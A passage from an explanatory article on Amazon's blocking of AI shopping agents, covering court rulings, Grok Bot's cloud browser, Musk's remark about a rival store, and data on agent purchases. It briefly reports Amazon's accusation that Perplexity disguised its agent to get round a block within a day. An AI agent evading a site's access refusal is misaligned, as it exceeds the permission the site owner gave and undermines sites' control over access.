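Amazon may have a promising contract claim against Perplexity, which once ran its own Amazon accounts. Anyone who opens an account normally accepts the Conditions of Use. Perplexity also allegedly promised in 2024 to keep agents off Amazon until the companies agreed terms, and that promise might bind it too. SpaceX is not known to have made any such promise about Grok Bot.

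Amazon could also accuse a maker of inducing customers to break their contracts. It would have to show that the maker knew about the Conditions of Use and intentionally caused the breach, and a letter like Kaba's would help prove knowledge. Amazon could also claim trespass to chattels, which means wrongfully interfering with someone's property. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California required damage to the computers or their operation, and an agent buying a desk lamp puts hardly more load on Amazon's servers than a person does.

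Blocking is simpler because Amazon doesn't have to prove anything in advance. It only needs to recognise the agent and refuse it. But the agent's maker can change the software and try again, as Amazon says Perplexity did within a day.

Amazon has more power over customers than over the makers of their agents, because it can enforce the Conditions of Use against a customer without suing anyone. Smith noted that the ruling leaves Amazon able to regulate access through its terms for users. Manic described the CFAA as "gone" by the time Amazon blocked Muse, but that overstates the effect of a preliminary ruling about one browser.

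Competition law has played little part so far. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon was trying to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. The judges did not decide an antitrust claim. Smith wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice", but only when considering whether it would serve the public interest, and he did not suggest that Amazon's own blocking breaks competition law.

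### Does Grok Bot's cloud computer make a difference?

No court is known to have applied the August ruling to Grok Bot, so any answer must be inferred from the judges' reasoning. With Comet, Amazon sends its page to the customer's laptop, and Perplexity receives a screenshot. Grok Bot's browser runs on a virtual machine in Cursor's cloud, so Amazon sends its page there, and the customer's laptop may never contact Amazon.

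This removes the fact that helped Perplexity most. Amazon could argue that a computer run by the agent's maker now sends requests to Amazon's servers, receives the replies and holds the signed-in session. That looks much more like entering a computer system than receiving a screenshot does. It also makes Grok Bot's situation more like *Power Ventures*, where Power used its own systems to act on Facebook with its users' consent.

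SpaceX could reply that the location of the browser does not change who is shopping. Amazon itself rents out virtual desktops through its WorkSpaces service. If someone uses one to order a book from another online shop, nobody would say that Amazon has accessed that shop's computers. Each Grok Bot user likewise has a computer assigned to their account, and the agent works there because the user asked it to.

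Grok Bot differs from a rented desktop in one respect, because a model, rather than the user, chooses each click. The court did not think that Perplexity accessed Amazon merely by supplying instructions on what to click, and a company that merely rents out a computer presumably doesn't access the sites its customers visit. The companies behind Grok Bot do both, and Smith's opinion does not settle whether that counts as access. Amazon could start from his remark about a maker's control over its agent to argue that it does.

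On balance, Grok Bot's use of a cloud browser weakens SpaceX's position but does not defeat it. The rule of lenity and the concern about turning ordinary customers into criminals still apply. It would be odd if asking an agent to buy a phone charger were lawful on a laptop but potentially criminal on a rented machine. However, a judge who followed the data as closely as Smith did could reasonably reach a different result for Grok Bot, so SpaceX cannot assume that Perplexity's victory protects it.

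Even then, Amazon would have to prove that the access was unauthorised. Under *Power Ventures*, SpaceX could initially rely on its customers' permission. It is unknown whether Amazon has sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. A customer received the warning of 15 October. Amazon might argue that SpaceX knew about it anyway, since Musk replied to complaints about the block, but a letter to the company would be much better evidence of an express refusal.

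Much would then depend on SpaceX's response. Kaba accused Perplexity of disguising its agent and deliberately getting round a block. SpaceX, by contrast, has published instructions telling Grok Bot not to get round CAPTCHAs, and Musk advised users to shop elsewhere. No report describes SpaceX changing the agent to get past Amazon's block. Amazon would have a stronger case than it has now if SpaceX did so after being refused access.

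The claim would probably not cover every visit. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that the CFAA's ban on unauthorised access probably does not apply to web pages that anyone can open without a password. An agent that only reads a lamp's price on a public page is therefore at less legal risk than one that signs in to a customer's account to buy the lamp.

Amazon would also have to choose whom to sue. If the company whose computer contacts Amazon is the one gaining access, the obvious defendant is Cursor, which runs the cloud machines. If it is the company that controls the agent, SpaceX's AI subsidiary is the more likely target. The second theory could be hard to apply when Grok Bot sends a task to another company's model, because that model may choose the clicks while its developer does not know that anyone is shopping on Amazon.

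## What did Musk say in reply, and did a rival store follow?

Musk replied to the block twice on 15 October. After a user posted the screenshot of Amazon's warning, he suggested letting Grok Bot buy from other websites, where it might also find lower prices, according to 凤凰网. The weekend before, he had similarly said Grok would find another way to buy things.

Musk's second reply was to the user whose Bot handled Amazon returns. In that post, which Anadolu Ajansı translated in full, the user wrote that Musk's answer to the block was to have the bot shop elsewhere, asked others whether they would switch stores for their bot, and told Musk it was time to open an "X Shop". Musk quoted the post and wrote, "Maybe we should start a competitor to Amazon," with a thinking-face emoji. His post's ID number dates it to 12:52 UTC, just before 8 a.m. in Texas and about seven hours after the pledge.

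He did not specify which company he meant by "we", what the store would sell or when it might open. The name "X Shop" came from the user, and Musk never adopted it. Some headlines made the remark sound firmer. Mullick's said Musk had hinted at a launch, while 财联社's dropped the "maybe" and said he thought a rival shopping site *should* exist. The articles were more careful. Mullick wrote that the exchange does not establish that Musk had begun developing a store, and 财联社 thought he might only be taunting Amazon. That is quite possible, since Musk already competes with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, in rockets and with Amazon itself in satellite internet.

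### Graham's case for a rival

A week earlier, the investor Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup funder Y Combinator, had made a serious argument for the same idea. On 8 October he called Amazon's ban on agents the first opportunity he had seen for a startup to compete with the company since it was founded, according to webindia123's *Paul Graham says Amazons AI agent restrictions could open door* (2026). He expects people to want agents to shop for them, and to want one that Amazon does not supply. He said the same opportunity exists with any business that bans agents, because a ban shows that customers are trying to use them. "Your usage restrictions are my opportunity," he wrote, adapting a line about competitors' profit margins that is usually credited to Bezos.

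Dvir Ginzburg (2026), who runs an AI company, makes a similar case from the shop's side in *If you block an AI agent*. Ginzburg warns that an agent turned away by a shop does not complain, but stops sending customers there. Grok Bot could behave this way because it can store summaries of earlier work. If those summaries show that Amazon refused its last order, it might begin the next search somewhere else, and Amazon would never learn that it had lost a sale.

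For Graham's argument to hold, irritated customers must also be able to get the same goods on acceptable terms from someone else, enough people must want agents to buy for them, and Amazon must keep its ban long enough for a newcomer to grow.

### What buyers can get elsewhere

Musk's advice works for many ordinary goods. Independent businesses make most of the sales on Amazon, and many also sell through their own websites or other marketplaces. Grok Bot bought Musk's Lego from Lego, and Shopify's catalogue is open to agents too. Some things, such as Kindle books, are hard to replace.

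Lower prices are less certain. If a lamp costs $30 on Amazon with free delivery and $27 in a small shop that charges $6 for postage, a customer whose agent picks the shop for its lower listed price pays $3 more in total. Someone who buys three things from three shops may also pay for postage three times and have three sets of return rules to follow, while an Amazon Prime member has already paid for fast delivery.

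Sellers may also have a reason not to charge less elsewhere. In a 2023 lawsuit, the FTC accused Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices on other sites, for example by making their products hard to find in its search results. Amazon disputes this. If the FTC is right, an agent will find fewer bargains outside Amazon than Musk suggested, at least for products also sold on Amazon.

Other businesses have also blocked agents from their sites. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, 2026) summarises a report that The Verge, a technology news site, published two days after Musk's replies. Delta had stopped agents from booking tickets, the banks JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab had blocked them from customer accounts, and Yelp admitted only agents that paid for its data. Users reported new blocks at Amtrak and Cars.com. Some blocks may be accidental, because anti-fraud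 systems can mistake a customer's agent for an attacker.

United Airlines followed with its own ban in November. The customer whose story prompted Musk's pledge had used Grok Bot to book a flight, so these bans affect the kind of purchase that Musk held up as a success. A traveller can choose another airline, but on some routes only one or two fly at a useful time.

The spread of bans supports Graham's claim that agents are trying to use many sites. The bans also make it harder for agents to serve their users for now, and Cory Doctorow (2026), in *Agents vs ecommerce*, expects them to last. Doctorow, a writer and critic of technology companies, argues that online shops profit from prices that are hard to compare, with fees that appear only late in the purchase. An agent that compares final prices threatens that income, so a plan that relies on shops welcoming agents requires them to act against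 their own interests. The incentive he describes is real, though his claim that such tactics account for all the growth in profitability at the largest firms is surely too strong.

In *The AI Debate*, the media entrepreneur John Battelle (2026) agrees that United's ban is about control of the customer, not safety, but he doubts it will last. A rival store would be worse off if such a ban ended than if it lasted. Building a large store takes years, while Amazon could admit agents by changing its software and terms, and its chief executive has already talked of finding ways to work with them. A newcomer that attracted customers mainly by admitting agents could quickly lose that advantage.

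### How much do agents actually buy?

Late-November sales figures suggest that people like asking AI what to buy but seldom let it place the order. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that over half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose, while agents placed about one order in 6,150.

Three days later, on Cyber Monday, Americans spent a record $15.6 billion online, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). If agents had the same share of orders that day and their orders were of average value, they bought about $2.5 million worth of goods nationwide. Those sales could not sustain a new store, even if it won all of them.

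Two larger figures do not measure purchases by customers' own agents. Adobe also found that AI traffic to shops had risen 91% in a year, but it was counting visits, including those by people who followed a link from a chatbot and paid by hand. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that brands with AI shopping agents increased their sales 69% faster than traditional retailers, but those agents are the brands' own assistants, like Amazon's. Companies that were already growing quickly may also have been the first to install them.

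Graham could reply that agents buy little because shops turn them away. The Black Friday ratio does not distinguish customers who did not want an agent from those whose agent failed at the checkout. Use of agents is also rising fast from a low base. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) wrote in *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots* that agents' web traffic grew eightfold between August and October. But even if agents' orders grew eightfold from their Black Friday level, they would make up only about one in 770 orders.

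Blocking cannot be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI scaled back checkout inside ChatGPT even though Walmart had agreed to sell there. The evidence so far favours designing a shop to be recommended by AI over designing one for agents to pay in.

### What a store needs besides an agent

Experts cited by Anadolu Ajansı thought a platform backed by Musk's companies could compete with Amazon but would need much more than an AI interface. How much more would depend on the kind of store. Mullick mentions several possibilities, including a marketplace on X and an interface through which agents buy from independent retailers. Amazon's model, which includes selling from its own stock, would be the most expensive to copy.

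| Kind of store | What Musk's companies would have to add | Who ships the goods and handles returns |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that buys from existing shops | Agreements with shops that now block it | Each shop |
| A marketplace on X | Sellers, checks on those sellers and a way to settle disputes | Mostly the sellers, under X's rules |
| A retailer with its own stock | Suppliers, warehouses, delivery and a returns operation | The new store |

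Grok Bot already does the first of these, so calling it a competitor to Amazon would change little for customers. A marketplace is a much bigger step. A new one has to attract buyers and sellers at the same time, because sellers follow buyers, who go where they find the most goods. Since 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act has also required American marketplaces to verify the identity and bank details of independent sellers who make at least 200 sales totaling $5,000 or more in a year.

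A marketplace could attract sellers by charging them less. One approach, suggested in an interview published by Fortune (2025), is to let sellers stay on Amazon but ask them for a lower price on the new site in return for lower costs. A small business might accept those terms even if a famous brand refused. In an invented example, a seller gets $40 for a lamp on Amazon, pays $6 in commission and spends $4 on advertising, which leaves $30. On a site that charges $4 and sells no advertising, the seller could drop the price to $34 and still keep $30. An agent that compares prices would find the cheaper lamp without advertising, which is the best version of Graham's argument.

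But the store would then have to do without advertising income. Tunguz estimates that advertisements and extras sold at checkout, such as insurance and warranties, equal 100% to 127% of operating profit at companies such as Amazon and United. A rival that gives up this income still has to pay for delivery and returns, and Amazon can use its advertising profits to keep both cheap.

By Graham's own reasoning, a store run by Musk would face another difficulty. If customers do not trust an Amazon agent to shop on Amazon, they have the same reason to distrust Grok Bot in a shop that belongs to SpaceX. To benefit from the opening Graham identified, the store would have to admit Meta's Muse and other competing agents on equal terms. Customers would still gain one advantage from SpaceX owning both the shop and the agent, because it could cancel a wrong order before it left the warehouse. That would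 also reduce the cost of honouring the pledge.

### Payments and shopping on X

Musk's companies have made more progress with payments than with shopping. Twitter had tried shopping before Musk bought it in October 2022. It held a live shopping broadcast with Walmart in 2021 and tested small product displays for merchants the next year, but customers paid on the merchants' own websites. In October 2023, X announced a partnership with Paris Hilton's media company that included live shopping. Hilton's company withdrew its advertising campaign from X a month later.

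By then Musk wanted to turn X into an "everything app", one service for messages, payments and much else. Fortune (2023) doubted he could, partly because PayPal and Amazon already dominated their markets and many people wanted nothing to do with a service he ran. Musk has experience with payments as a co-founder of PayPal. In October 2023 he told employees that he expected X to offer full financial services by the end of 2024.

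X and Visa announced their partnership for X Money, a payment service similar to Venmo, in January 2025, Fortune reported at the time. X Money rolled out in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk said money doesn’t matter* (2026), about a year and a half after Musk's deadline. In August, X added tools from the crypto payments company MoonPay, which had already released software that lets AI agents manage wallets and trade by themselves, according to Fortune (2026).

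SpaceX also acquired X when it bought xAI, so one company now has the agent, the payment service and a large audience. It still lacks goods and a way to deliver them. Its closest move toward retail is Go, the assistant it launched with the delivery company Gopuff. Axios reported in June that a customer can describe an occasion, such as a game-watching party, and Go chooses products using data from earlier purchases. Partnerships like this would let Musk expand in retail without building a competitor to Amazon, but customers could buy only what the partner sells.

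### After 15 October

There is no sign that the store has moved beyond Musk's remark. On 17 October Sakshi Post (2026) described it as still under discussion, with no launch date or business plan. More than a month later, International Business Times still wrote that Musk was "floating" the idea. No product or further statement from him about a store is known up to early December, and the press coverage mentions no company filing, trade mark application or hiring for one. A small team could still be working on a shop privately, since that could go unnoticed for months. But a marketplace would need thousands of sellers, and recruiting them would be hard to hide.

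Grok Bot did gain more ways to pay, with Shop Pay and X Money added by November. This fits Musk's first reply, to shop elsewhere, much better than his second.

Musk also kept promoting the agent as a shopper. In late November he was recommending it for finding the best Black Friday discounts and checking that they were real, according to *Elon Musk quiere acabar con las falsas ofertas del Black Friday* (Delgado, 2026), an article on a Spanish technology site.

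An agent can do this only if it can find out what the product cost before the sale. In the European Union, a shop that advertises a discount must generally show the lowest price of the previous 30 days, so Grok Bot could read it from the page. American shops have no such general duty, so the agent would need a price-tracking website or its own records. If Amazon still blocks the agent, it also cannot check Amazon's current offer directly. A customer who asks for the best price on a present may therefore get a price that leaves out the country's largest online shop, and may want to check Amazon before letting the agent pay.
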